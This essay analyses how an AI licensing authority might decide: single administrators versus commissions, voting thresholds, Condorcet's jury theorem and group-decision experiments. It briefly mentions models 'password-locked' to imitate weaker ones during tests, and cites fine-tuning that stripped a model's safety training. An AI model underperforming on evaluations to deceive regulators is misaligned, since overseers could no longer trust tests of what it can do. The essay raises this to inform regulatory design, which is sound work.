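# Commissions, advisory committees and recorded dissent in an AI licensing authority

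## The licensing decision and the ways one decider can get it wrong

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model nearly as capable as the best systems of its time, or one of those systems itself. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves when to train one, who may use it and whether to publish it. Under a licensing regime, they would first need permission from a public body, the licensing authority, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate before selling a new type of plane.

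When developers decide separately, an over-cautious one holds back only its own model, and a careless one can harm people well beyond its own customers but doesn't set the rule for its competitors. An authority's mistake binds every developer under it and affects everyone who would have used the model, so a good deal depends on who inside the authority decides. The simplest arrangement is to give one official the legal power to grant, refuse or suspend a licence. A legislature that doesn't want to rely on one person can give the power to a commission, add an advisory committee of outside experts, or have officials who disagree record their disagreement in writing. All of these take time, and the delay can do harm too.

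### What a licence would permit, and when

A regulator can attach conditions to a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, proposes that the regulator issue a "model deployment card" listing the conditions under which a developer may deploy a model. Any other deployment would be illegal. The card might allow access through a website but forbid publishing the model itself, or require monitoring and an emergency shutdown procedure. Whether the regulator should license a model could therefore depend on how it will be used.

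An authority could require a licence before training, before a developer uses the model internally, or before release. The argument for starting at training is that a trained model is worth stealing even before anyone uses it, so *Certified Safe* would have the regulator check security before the training run begins. But nobody knows at that point exactly what the model will be able to do, so permission to train can't settle whether the finished model is safe to release. Regulators would have to go by a proxy, usually the amount of computation the developer plans to use. An opinion piece at Tech Policy Press grants that this number is measurable and known in advance, but points out that later steps that need little computation, such as further training on a narrow task, can change a model's abilities without crossing any computation threshold.

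Internal use is harder to police. A firm's own engineers can use a finished model without any customer seeing it, and the firm could copy the model for that purpose the day after a supervised training run ends. *Certified Safe* counts this kind of unsanctioned deployment among the problems that still need significant work, and relies on whistleblowers to expose it.

A developer can release a model in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal when a licensing decision is wrong. It can keep the model on computers it controls and let customers send requests, in which case it can switch the service off if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the model's weights, a single computer file containing the huge set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model and is in roughly the same position as if they had trained it.

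Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. Regulators of physical goods can often partly reverse a mistake. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the 234 gallons still in circulation. In early 2024 the FAA grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can easily make more copies, and a regulator can't recall copies from people nobody can identify. Built-in safeguards don't reliably survive either. *Certified Safe* cites research in which outsiders undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a model with published weights, by training it a little further.

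### False approval and false refusal

The authority makes a false approval when it licenses a model it should have refused, and a false refusal when it refuses or delays a model it should have licensed.

An authority can make a false approval or a false refusal when judging models with the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Suppose a developer applies to publish the weights of a comparable model, and the authority approves after its examiners find little ability to write working attacks. If outsiders connect the model to better software tools a month later and the attacks work, the authority has made a false approval. Now suppose another developer wants to give only hospitals and local utilities monitored access to such a model, so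 that they can find the holes in their own systems. The authority makes a false refusal if the safeguards are sound but it refuses, or takes half a year to agree, and intruders get in through a hole the model would have found.

How cautious should the authority be? Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence it has, that the model ought to be refused. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false refusal. Granting the licence has an expected cost of *pA*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Granting is the better choice when

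*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false approval would do nine times the harm of a false refusal, the authority should refuse once *p* passes 10 percent. *A* is larger for published weights than for a hosted service, because nobody can correct the error. *R* may be smaller than it looks if the developer can reapply next month with better evidence. Reasonable people will still disagree about the values of *A* and *R*.

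### Three sources of error

A single administrator can make the wrong decision because information is missing. *Certified Safe* recounts the Volkswagen emissions case, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators could not reach the right answer from the test results. They learned the truth in August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. Developers can similarly "password-lock" an AI model so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. Information can also be missing without deceit. The laboratory that cleared Elixir Sulfanilamide checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but never tested whether it was poisonous.

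An administrator can also have good information and judge it badly. For example, a model might pass every required test, while the application file shows that all the tests used short written questions and that the developer plans to let the model operate a web browser by itself. An administrator who counts the passes and approves the application makes an error that more data would not have prevented, because the file already showed that the tests did not match the planned use. *Certified Safe* warns that its own method carries this risk, since very specific requirements can create "an illusion of safety assurance."

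Pressure or bias can lead an administrator who understands the evidence perfectly well to decide for some other reason, such as a minister's wishes, a future job or dislike of the applicant. After the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government's poor relations with the company made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive at all. The article is commentary and does not prove a bad motive, but it describes how even a sound decision looks suspect, a problem peculiar to decisions made without published tests or reasons. Career concerns can create a less obvious bias. A false approval can produce victims and an inquiry, while people harmed by a false refusal often never learn of it, so an official protecting a career will tend to act as though *A* were larger than it is for the public.

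Real cases mix these sources of error. *Certified Safe* reports that in 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a certification requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems on the aircraft. The FAA both lacked information and gave way to an applicant. A lone reviewer can also get it right. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects that the drug caused abroad.

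### What the three devices are for

A commission is a body of several members who hold the licensing power jointly and decide by vote. It is mainly meant to guard against bad judgment, because if one member misreads the evidence, the others may not. It should also be harder to pressure, since someone who wants a particular outcome has to sway several people, and a legislature can protect each of them from dismissal. It does little about missing information when all the members read the same file, since they will all be wrong if that file is misleading.

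An advisory committee is a group of outside experts who give a formal opinion that the decider may reject. It mostly supplies knowledge that the authority's staff lack, for instance that a particular test is easy to cheat. It also gives the decider a second reading of the technical evidence. It offers less protection against political pressure, because a minister who controls the administrator can have the administrator ignore the committee, although a published opinion makes this more awkward.

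Recorded dissent is a written disagreement with a decision, which the authority keeps in the official file and often publishes. It adds no vote and can't stop a licence. It is meant mainly to counter pressure and bias, because an official who overrules a colleague knows that a court or legislature may later read the colleague's reasons. It can also bring missing information to light if the dissenter writes early enough for the decider to respond. A dissent that arrives after the weights are published can help only with the next case.

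### Two proposals from 2024

*Certified Safe* (2024) and "An FDA for AI?" (2024), a paper by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, treat AI licensing as a case of approval regulation. Under approval regulation, a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments.

*Certified Safe* sets out the procedure step by step. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) reports this to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. No model at the time was that large. The developer then applies for permission to train, submitting a full description of the model, a timetable, forecasts of the model's capabilities at successive stages, and its safety and security measures. During training, the regulator compares the forecasts with test results and can halt the run if the model is far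 more capable than forecast. Meanwhile, the developer and regulator draw up a list of requirements for release and plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats a sample of them. If the model meets every requirement, the developer gets its deployment card. Inspections and incident reports continue after release.

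A Board makes the decision at each gate. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, the senior officials assigned to the project and any consultants the Board requests. The outside experts help make the decision, whereas an advisory committee would only advise on it. The description of the Board doesn't specify its size, a voting rule or a procedure for members who disagree. A Board of three that needs unanimity and a Board of fifteen that decides by simple majority would both fit the description, but they would make very different mistakes. The kind of agency is also left open. The proposal places its regulator in the Department of Energy for concreteness, but according to the proposal the scheme would work equally well elsewhere.

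*Certified Safe* credits Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell with two further objections. AI's risks are so new that nobody may be able to write a complete list of requirements, and a regulator that relies on an applicant's experiments may not be able to trust the results. Both objections concern what the decider can know, so they apply to a commission as much as to a single administrator and don't help settle how many people should decide.

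### Who could block a model in December 2026

No statute empowers a US federal agency to license frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review, in which developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and a commentary at Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute. The National Security Agency consults two other offices and then sets the classified threshold that brings a model under review, which makes it close to a single decider with advisers. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order also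 has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

In practice the government has gone further. Claude Fable 5 was suspended after an export-control directive of 12 June barred non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the export rules as a strained legal basis, partly because the Commerce Department, which administers them, had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that two weeks after the directive OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

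The administration completed its review framework in August and, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had still not published it in September. Critics now speak of licensing in all but name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, and the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, both use the phrase "de facto." The label fits what happened to GPT-5.6 better than it fits the text of the order. It is difficult to judge whether the label fits the framework while the framework stays secret.

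American states have less power to stop a release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, found that a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included this duty. On 16 November 2026 a California state agency proposed letting officials order an immediate halt when there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe. The legislature would have to approve this first, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Congress was still drafting its own bills at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy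 Roundup* (2026).

The European Commission has a firmer legal basis. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't amount to licensing, because a developer needs no permission from the Commission before release. A recall order would also do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

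### The test for adding a second judgment

The test for any of the three devices is whether it reduces errors per decision by enough to justify the time it adds. Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose an authority handles 100 applications, ten of them for models it ought to refuse. A single administrator wrongly licenses two of those ten and wrongly refuses nine of the other ninety. With an advisory committee the mistakes fall to one and six, and every decision takes six weeks longer. The committee has prevented one false approval and three false refusals. In exchange, the 84 safe models that still get their licences have waited 504 weeks between them. If *w* is the cost of holding up a safe model for one week, the committee is worth having when

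*A* + 3*R* > 504*w*.

The answer can depend on the kind of licence. For published weights, *A* may be so large that the six weeks are worthwhile. For a small update to a hosted service, which the developer can withdraw the same afternoon, the six weeks may do more harm than they prevent.

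## Setting the number of votes needed to approve

A legislature that creates a commission also has to set the approval threshold, the number of votes needed to grant a licence. With the same five members, requiring three votes leads to very different mistakes than requiring all five. A badly chosen threshold can do more harm than leaving the decision to one official.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

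The classic reason to expect a group to decide better than one person is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that a group is choosing between two options, one of them correct, and that each member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of the other members. A majority of an odd-numbered group is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

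Take a commission of five whose members are each right 70 percent of the time. The figure is invented, but it will serve as the example from here on. Each member votes to approve 70 percent of safe models (those the authority ought to license) and 30 percent of unsafe ones. Let *q* be the probability that a member approves a given model. The probability that at least *k* of *n* members approve it is

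Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. For an unsafe model *q* is 0.3. The probability of exactly three approvals is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent. Four approvals have a probability of 2.8 percent and five have 0.2 percent, so a majority licenses 16.3 percent of unsafe models. The same sum shows that it refuses 16.3 percent of safe ones. One member deciding alone would make each mistake 30 percent of the time.

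Extra members help less and less. Majority error is 21.6 percent with three members, 16.3 with five, 12.6 with seven and 9.9 with nine.

Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* also states the theorem's reverse, that a larger group does worse if each member is right less than half the time. Reviewers who are usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which lying witnesses seem honest. In licensing, the equivalent is a password-locked model that imitates a weaker one during tests. If such a model fools each commissioner 70 percent of the time, a majority of the five will license it 84 percent of the time.

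Real commissioners also differ in ability. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended the theorem to groups whose members do. But majority voting may not be the best rule for such a group. Suppose one commissioner is right 90 percent of the time and the other four 65 percent, so that the average is still 70. The majority errs in 15.8 percent of cases. If the authority knew who the best commissioner was, following that person's judgment would cut this to 10 percent.

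### What a higher threshold costs

Condorcet's theorem treats all mistakes alike. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) distinguishes false approvals from false refusals and analyzes how many approvals a group should require. In its model, each member examines a project and reports only approval or disapproval, and the project goes ahead if at least *k* of the *n* members approve. Raising *k* always reduces false approvals and increases false refusals.

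In the five-member example, requiring four votes instead of three cuts false approvals from 16.3 to 3.1 percent of unsafe models but raises false refusals from 16.3 to 47.2 percent of safe ones. Requiring all five votes cuts false approvals to 0.2 percent and raises false refusals to 83.2 percent.

Choosing between these rules also requires knowing the share of applications that are for unsafe models and the relative harm of the two mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the models are unsafe. The table shows the total harm from 1,000 applications, counting each false refusal as 1 unit and each false approval first as 20 units and then as 200.

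| Rule | Unsafe models licensed | Safe models refused | Cost at 20 to 1 | Cost at 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 30% | 30% | 585 | 3,285 |
| 1 vote of 5 | 83.2% | 0.2% | 834 | 8,322 |
| 2 votes of 5 | 47.2% | 3.1% | 501 | 4,747 |
| 3 votes of 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 318 | 1,786 |
| 4 votes of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 479 | 756 |
| 5 votes of 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 793 | 815 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | 950 | 950 |

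The best threshold is three votes at 20 to 1 and four at 200 to 1. At 20 to 1, a commission that requires a unanimous vote does worse than a single administrator would.

The switch from three votes to four follows from the earlier rule for weighing the cost of a false approval, *A*, against the cost of a false refusal, *R*. Under that rule, the authority should grant a licence when the odds that the model is safe are better than *A*/*R*. Before anyone votes, the odds are 19 to 1. Each vote to approve multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote to refuse divides them by 7/3. Three approvals and two refusals therefore leave the odds at about 44 to 1, which is good enough if *A*/*R* is 20 but not if it is 200. Four approvals and one refusal bring them to 241 to 1. The best threshold is therefore three votes when *A*/*R* is between about 8 and 44, and four when it is between 44 and 241.

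One statute could set different thresholds for different licences. For example, it might require four votes for a licence to publish weights and three for a hosted service. The exact cut-offs are only as accurate as the 70 percent and 5 percent figures used to calculate them, and an AI authority would begin with poor estimates of both.

Some results in Sah and Stiglitz don't depend on particular numbers. The best threshold rises when a larger share of applications is bad, or when bad projects do more damage. It also rises with the size of the commission, but by less than one vote for each new member. If members are equally prone to both mistakes, it rises by about one vote for every two members added, and it moves towards a simple majority as members get better at judging. In the example, if each commissioner were right 92 percent of the time, three votes would be enough even at 200 to 1.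 A threshold that suits an authority with crude tests may therefore be too high once the tests improve.

Vacancies can change the threshold without anyone deciding to. If the statute requires three votes and one of the five seats is empty, three of the remaining four members must approve. False approvals fall to 8.4 percent, and false refusals more than double, to 34.8 percent. If the statute requires a majority of participating members, the number of votes needed changes with attendance, so the drafter has to set the threshold and the quorum together.

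### Comparison with a stricter administrator

A legislature that only wants more caution doesn't need a commission, since it can tell a single administrator to be stricter. Sah and Stiglitz describe a decision-maker who sees an imperfect signal of a project's value and approves the project only if the signal is above a chosen level. Raising that level has the same two effects as requiring more votes: fewer bad projects are approved, and more good ones are rejected.

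To compare the two fairly, suppose the administrator gives each model a safety score. Scores for safe and unsafe models follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and a pass mark halfway between them gives the usual 70 percent accuracy. If the administrator raises the pass mark until only 3.1 percent of unsafe models get through, the same as under the four-vote rule, the administrator refuses 79 percent of safe models, while the commission refuses 47 percent. The commission's advantage comes from telling safe models from unsafe ones more accurately, which lets it refuse fewer safe models for the same protection. If approving an unsafe model is 200 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the administrator's best pass mark gives a loss of about 937, hardly better than refusing everything, compared with 756 for the commission.

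But the extra accuracy comes from having five separate reviews, and an administrator could have those too. If five staff members scored each model and the administrator averaged their scores, false refusals would be only 32 percent at the same 3.1 percent rate of false approvals. That is better than the commission's result, because a yes or no vote doesn't show how sure each reviewer was. Sah and Stiglitz rule out this kind of pooling by assuming that it is impractical or impossible for people to share everything they know, so they share only their votes.

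How realistic that is for AI licensing depends on what is being judged. Scores on a standard test are easy to average, but a judgment about whether a developer's safeguards will hold up against determined attackers is much harder to put on a common scale. An administrator can also ignore the average, for good reasons or bad, whereas a commissioner with a vote is harder to ignore. If staff reviews are good and the administrator uses them honestly, the case for a commission has to rest more on resisting pressure and bias than on improving accuracy.

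### Voting together or one after another

An authority could also have officials review an application in turn, each passing it up only if satisfied. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It licenses the same models as a commission that requires a unanimous vote, but it needs fewer reviews because the first refusal ends the process. With five officials and the example's numbers, the average application gets 2.7 reviews instead of five. Approvals take longer, however. If each review takes four weeks, five commissioners working in parallel can finish in four weeks, while approval through the hierarchy takes twenty.

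Discussion adds to the time the commission needs. Sah and Stiglitz note that discussion time grows in proportion to the number of members if each addresses the whole group, and much faster if they talk in pairs. If each talk takes half a day, five members need two and a half days to address the group in turn, or ten days if each member speaks to every colleague separately.

The opposite extreme is what they call a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it. This resembles a world without licensing, where several developers can build much the same model. Suppose five developers could each release the same unsafe model, and each judges it correctly 70 percent of the time. At least one will release it 83 percent of the time, which is the figure in the table's row for one vote of five.

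There is still a serious case for decentralised choice. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) found the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. A polyarchy rarely misses a good project, which makes it attractive when most projects are good and the bad ones do limited damage. Their later paper shows that this advantage shrinks as bad projects become more common or more damaging. People on both sides can accept the model and still disagree about how much damage one bad release can do.

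### When members make the same mistake

The analysis so far assumes that commissioners err independently, but they may not, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that anything that influences several voters, such as shared evidence or a shared method, makes their votes correlated. Five commissioners reading one developer's test results share evidence, and if they all trained in the same field, they probably share a method too. If voting is open, later voters may also copy earlier ones, which is a concern with drug panels as well.

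Suppose that in half of all cases the five commissioners share a single judgment, which is right 70 percent of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently. The majority is then wrong in 23.2 percent of cases, the average of 30 and 16.3 percent, and the commission loses half of its advantage over the single administrator. Even an enormous commission would be wrong in 15 percent of cases, because adding members does not reduce the 30 percent error rate in the half where everyone thinks alike.

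Correlated error does even more damage when the threshold is strict. Requiring unanimity cuts false approvals to 0.2 percent if members judge independently, but only to 15.1 percent with the shared judgments, because in half the cases all five members share a single judgment. A unanimous vote by independent members would raise the odds that a model is safe from 19 to 1 to about 1,300 to 1, but here it raises them only to about 55 to 1. At a cost ratio of 200 to 1, even the best threshold, four votes, then costs 2,020 units, more than twice as much as refusing everything.

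Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, found that a majority can still be more accurate than a single member when votes are correlated, provided the correlation isn't too high. Free speech helps keep the correlation down by exposing people to different views. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a small jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding members helps. He also found that negative correlation, where one member tends to be right when another is wrong, makes a jury more accurate.

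Dietrich (2008) argued that no single understanding of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises. Across all cases, reviewers may well be right more often than not, but their errors are linked. Among cases with a particular body of evidence, their errors are no longer linked, but some bodies of evidence are misleading, and most reviewers will get those cases wrong.

An authority gains more from giving its commissioners different evidence than from adding seats. One commissioner could work from the developer's results while another has outside testers attack the model. This takes time and money, but it helps with the half of the cases that no voting rule can improve.

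### Why unanimity can backfire

A commissioner who wants the best outcome might vote against her own reading of the file. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed how this can undermine a unanimity rule in criminal juries, where a conviction needs every juror's vote. If a commission must be unanimous to approve a model, licensing an unsafe model corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

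Under unanimity, a commissioner's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all approve. Suppose her own reading is unfavourable and she thinks approving an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If the other four vote honestly and all approve, the odds that the model is safe are 241 to 1, even after she counts her own reading. She should therefore approve, since the odds exceed 20 to 1. But if the others reason in the same way, their approvals are weaker evidence that the model is safe, and she has less reason to approve.

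When approval requires all five votes, the commission reaches an equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no member gains by departing from, if commissioners with unfavourable readings approve about 56 percent of the time. It then licenses 16.1 percent of unsafe models and refuses 50.5 percent of safe ones. A simple majority rule licenses almost the same share of unsafe models, 16.3 percent, and refuses less than a third as many safe ones. In equilibrium, a four-vote rule licenses 10.3 percent of unsafe models and refuses 36.4 percent of safe ones, so requiring a fourth vote improves safety, but requiring a fifth loses nearly all of that improvement.

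Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that larger juries don't solve the problem. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the "jury paradox", restates their result that, under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows.

How badly unanimity backfires depends on how much worse the commissioners consider a false approval than a false refusal. If they consider it 200 times worse, those with unfavourable readings vote to approve less than 3 percent of the time, and the results are nearly the same as with honest voting. But if a legislature imposes unanimity because it fears false approvals more than the commissioners do, the commissioners can undo much of the legislature's caution without breaking any rule. Under simple majority, commissioners who consider a false approval 20 times worse have no reason to vote against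 their own readings.

Sah and Stiglitz had also studied strategic voting, with more reassuring results. In their analysis, members who are right more often than not do best by following their own assessments, whatever the threshold. But they compared this only with voting the opposite way. They did not consider members who approve regardless of what they see, as the commissioner does when she approves despite her doubts.

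One good reply to the 1998 result is *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, which adds two features of real trials to the model, discussion before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial. Commissioners who weigh the two mistakes alike have no reason to hide what they found from each other. In the example, they could take a straw poll, see how many readings were favourable, and all approve if there were at least three. The extra false refusals would disappear, and the rate of each mistake would be 16.3 percent. Unanimity would then be no stricter than majority rule, so a legislature that chose it for caution would not get the extra caution it wanted.

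Discussion works less well if the commissioners disagree about how bad a wrong approval is compared with a wrong refusal. A member who would approve on three favourable readings may overstate the evidence to win over a colleague who wants four. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants voted strategically under unanimity, but the groups' decisions didn't fully match the theory.

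Allowing a mistrial also changes the calculation. Suppose a panel of five commissioners must be unanimous to approve a licence or finally refuse it, and a fresh panel rehears any case that splits the first. A commissioner with doubts can now send the application to a new panel instead of having to approve it or block it for good. At 20 to 1, if rehearings carry no penalty, her best choice is to vote honestly, and the panels eventually make the wrong decision in only 1.4 percent of cases. But they split in 83 percent of hearings, so an application needs almost six hearings on average, each before five new commissioners.

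## What comparisons of groups and single deciders have found

The economist Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where a committee sets interest rates, and left thinking that committees are slow to change course. Even so, a 1999 survey found that 79 of 88 central banks set interest rates with some form of committee. Blinder and another economist, John Morgan, tested in a laboratory whether groups are slower than individuals and whether they make better decisions.

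### Interest rates set by students

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) ran two experiments at Princeton, each with 100 students in groups of five. Every student did the same task both alone and with the group, so differences in ability between students can't explain the results.

In the first experiment, players drew balls from an electronic urn that began half blue and half red. At some random point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 percent of one colour. Players could draw as many balls as they liked, up to 40, before guessing which colour had become more common. Their score was

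*S* = 40 + 60*C* − *L*,

where *C* is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the number of draws between the change and the guess, whichever came first. A wrong guess therefore cost as much as sixty draws of delay.

In the second experiment, the students ran a simple model economy for 20 simulated quarters by setting the interest rate, aiming for 5 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation. At a random time, demand rose or fell permanently, and the students had to spot this among smaller random movements. They lost one point for every tenth of a percentage point by which they missed either target, and ten points each time they changed the rate.

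Individuals guessed the wrong colour 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for groups. Individuals also first moved the interest rate in the wrong direction 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for groups.

That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the jury theorem would give for independent errors. If five people each erred independently 15.7 percent of the time, their majority would be wrong about 3 percent of the time. The groups probably fell short of this because all five members watched the same urn, so an unlucky run of balls could mislead them all. The groups' advantage in the urn experiment also shrank with practice. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the advantage in accuracy fell from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

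Blinder and Morgan found no significant difference in speed between groups and individuals, measured by how much data they wanted before acting. Groups waited for 6.6 draws after the urn changed, and individuals waited for 6.4. In the model economy, groups reacted slightly sooner. Blinder and Morgan didn't time the discussions, but they were "quite certain" that groups took more time.

A licensing authority has to care about both how much testing it requires and how long it takes to decide. The experiments give some reason to think that a commission won't demand more tests than a single administrator would, but no reason to think it will finish sooner. Five people's time also costs more than one person's. An extra hour of discussion hardly matters for a central bank that meets on fixed dates, but the delay may matter to a developer who has to wait until five commissioners have a free week.

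Blinder and Morgan also had each group decide by majority in some rounds and unanimously in others. The results were almost identical. In the urn experiment, groups were right 89.2 percent of the time under majority rule and 89.5 percent under unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always joined them immediately.

The approval threshold may still matter in licensing. Students who couldn't agree on a colour drew another ball and lost a point, whereas a developer gets no licence if the commission can't reach the votes it needs. The students also had no reason to hold out, since they all earned the same score.

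### Where the improvement comes from

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar experiment for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics. They wanted to know why groups do better. In the committee rounds, each of the five members entered an interest rate and the computer applied the median. Only half of these rounds allowed discussion.

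Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. Part of this gap comes from inexperience, because the individual average includes the students' first attempts. When the students played alone again at the end, they averaged 51, which is a fairer figure to compare with the committees' 68.

One cause of the remaining gap is that a median ignores extreme votes, so a member with a badly mistaken idea of how the economy works does little damage. But committees also beat the final solo scores of their own middle-ranked members by 12.9 points. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute this to members pooling their judgment and learning from one another's votes.

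The researchers detected no effect from discussion. Committees averaged 67 with discussion and 69 without it. Members could already see the same economic data and everyone else's votes, so they may have had little to add. The researchers expected discussion to be worth more in real policymaking.

Committees beat every member except the one who did best in the final solo rounds. But people may not know who the best member is until they have a record of decisions to judge by.

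Some individuals lost control of the model economy and finished rounds with large negative scores, while only one committee round ended below zero, at −1.8. Committee scores also varied less. In the model economy at Princeton, their standard deviation was 4.7, compared with 10.1 for individuals. A licensing authority that is more concerned about one disastrous approval than about several mediocre decisions should value this reduction in extreme results at least as much as the higher average.

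### Larger groups and groups with leaders

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate experiment with 252 students at Berkeley. This time groups had four or eight members, and about half had a leader. The leader was the student with the best solo score, who spoke for the group, broke ties and earned double points.

The groups again did better than individuals and again wanted about the same amount of data before acting. The table gives the averages from all four experiments. The scoring rules differ, so scores can be compared within a row but not between the London row and the others.

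| Experiment | Students | Score alone | Score in a group | Data seen before acting, alone and in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton urn (Blinder and Morgan) | 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 and 6.6 draws |
| Princeton economy (Blinder and Morgan) | 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 and 2.30 quarters |
| London economy (Lombardelli and colleagues) | 170 | 41 | 68 | Not tested |
| Berkeley economy (Blinder and Morgan) | 252 | 81.1 | 86.6 | About 3.3 quarters for both |

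Doubling the group from four to eight added 2.3 points to the average score, or 1.3 after an adjustment for the members' ability. Even the larger figure is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The larger groups were no faster and no better at choosing the right direction. Their small advantage seems to come from changing the interest rate less often and so incurring fewer ten-point penalties. This is weak support for a large commission, especially if each extra seat makes meetings harder to arrange.

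Leaders made no measurable difference, even though they had outscored the other members by 10.8 points on average when playing alone. Blinder and Morgan warn against reading too much into this. Their leaders were chosen for skill at the task, without regard to whether they could manage people, and had ninety minutes to earn the group's respect. Everyone also agreed on the goal, and nobody faced a crisis. The chair of a real commission may set the agenda and direct the staff, powers the experiment left out.

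### Facts that only one member knows

The students in these experiments all saw the same data when they decided together. Members of a real commission often know different things, and pooling that knowledge is one of the main reasons to have a commission. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested how well groups do this.

Researchers asked university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four of both. The rest of the information was neutral. Some groups of four got the full description of every candidate. In other groups, each member got all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The descriptions of the rivals were more flattering. A looked weak to each member, but together the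 members had enough information to see that A was the strongest. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

Of the 18 groups whose members had full information, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups whose information was scattered among their members. The researchers had warned every member that others in their group might know things they did not.

Discussion often made matters worse. In the version where the partial descriptions favoured B, 61 percent of members preferred B before they met and 75 percent did afterwards. Stasser and Titus asked people what they remembered and found that discussion had mostly reminded them of the winner's good points, which nearly everyone had known from the start.

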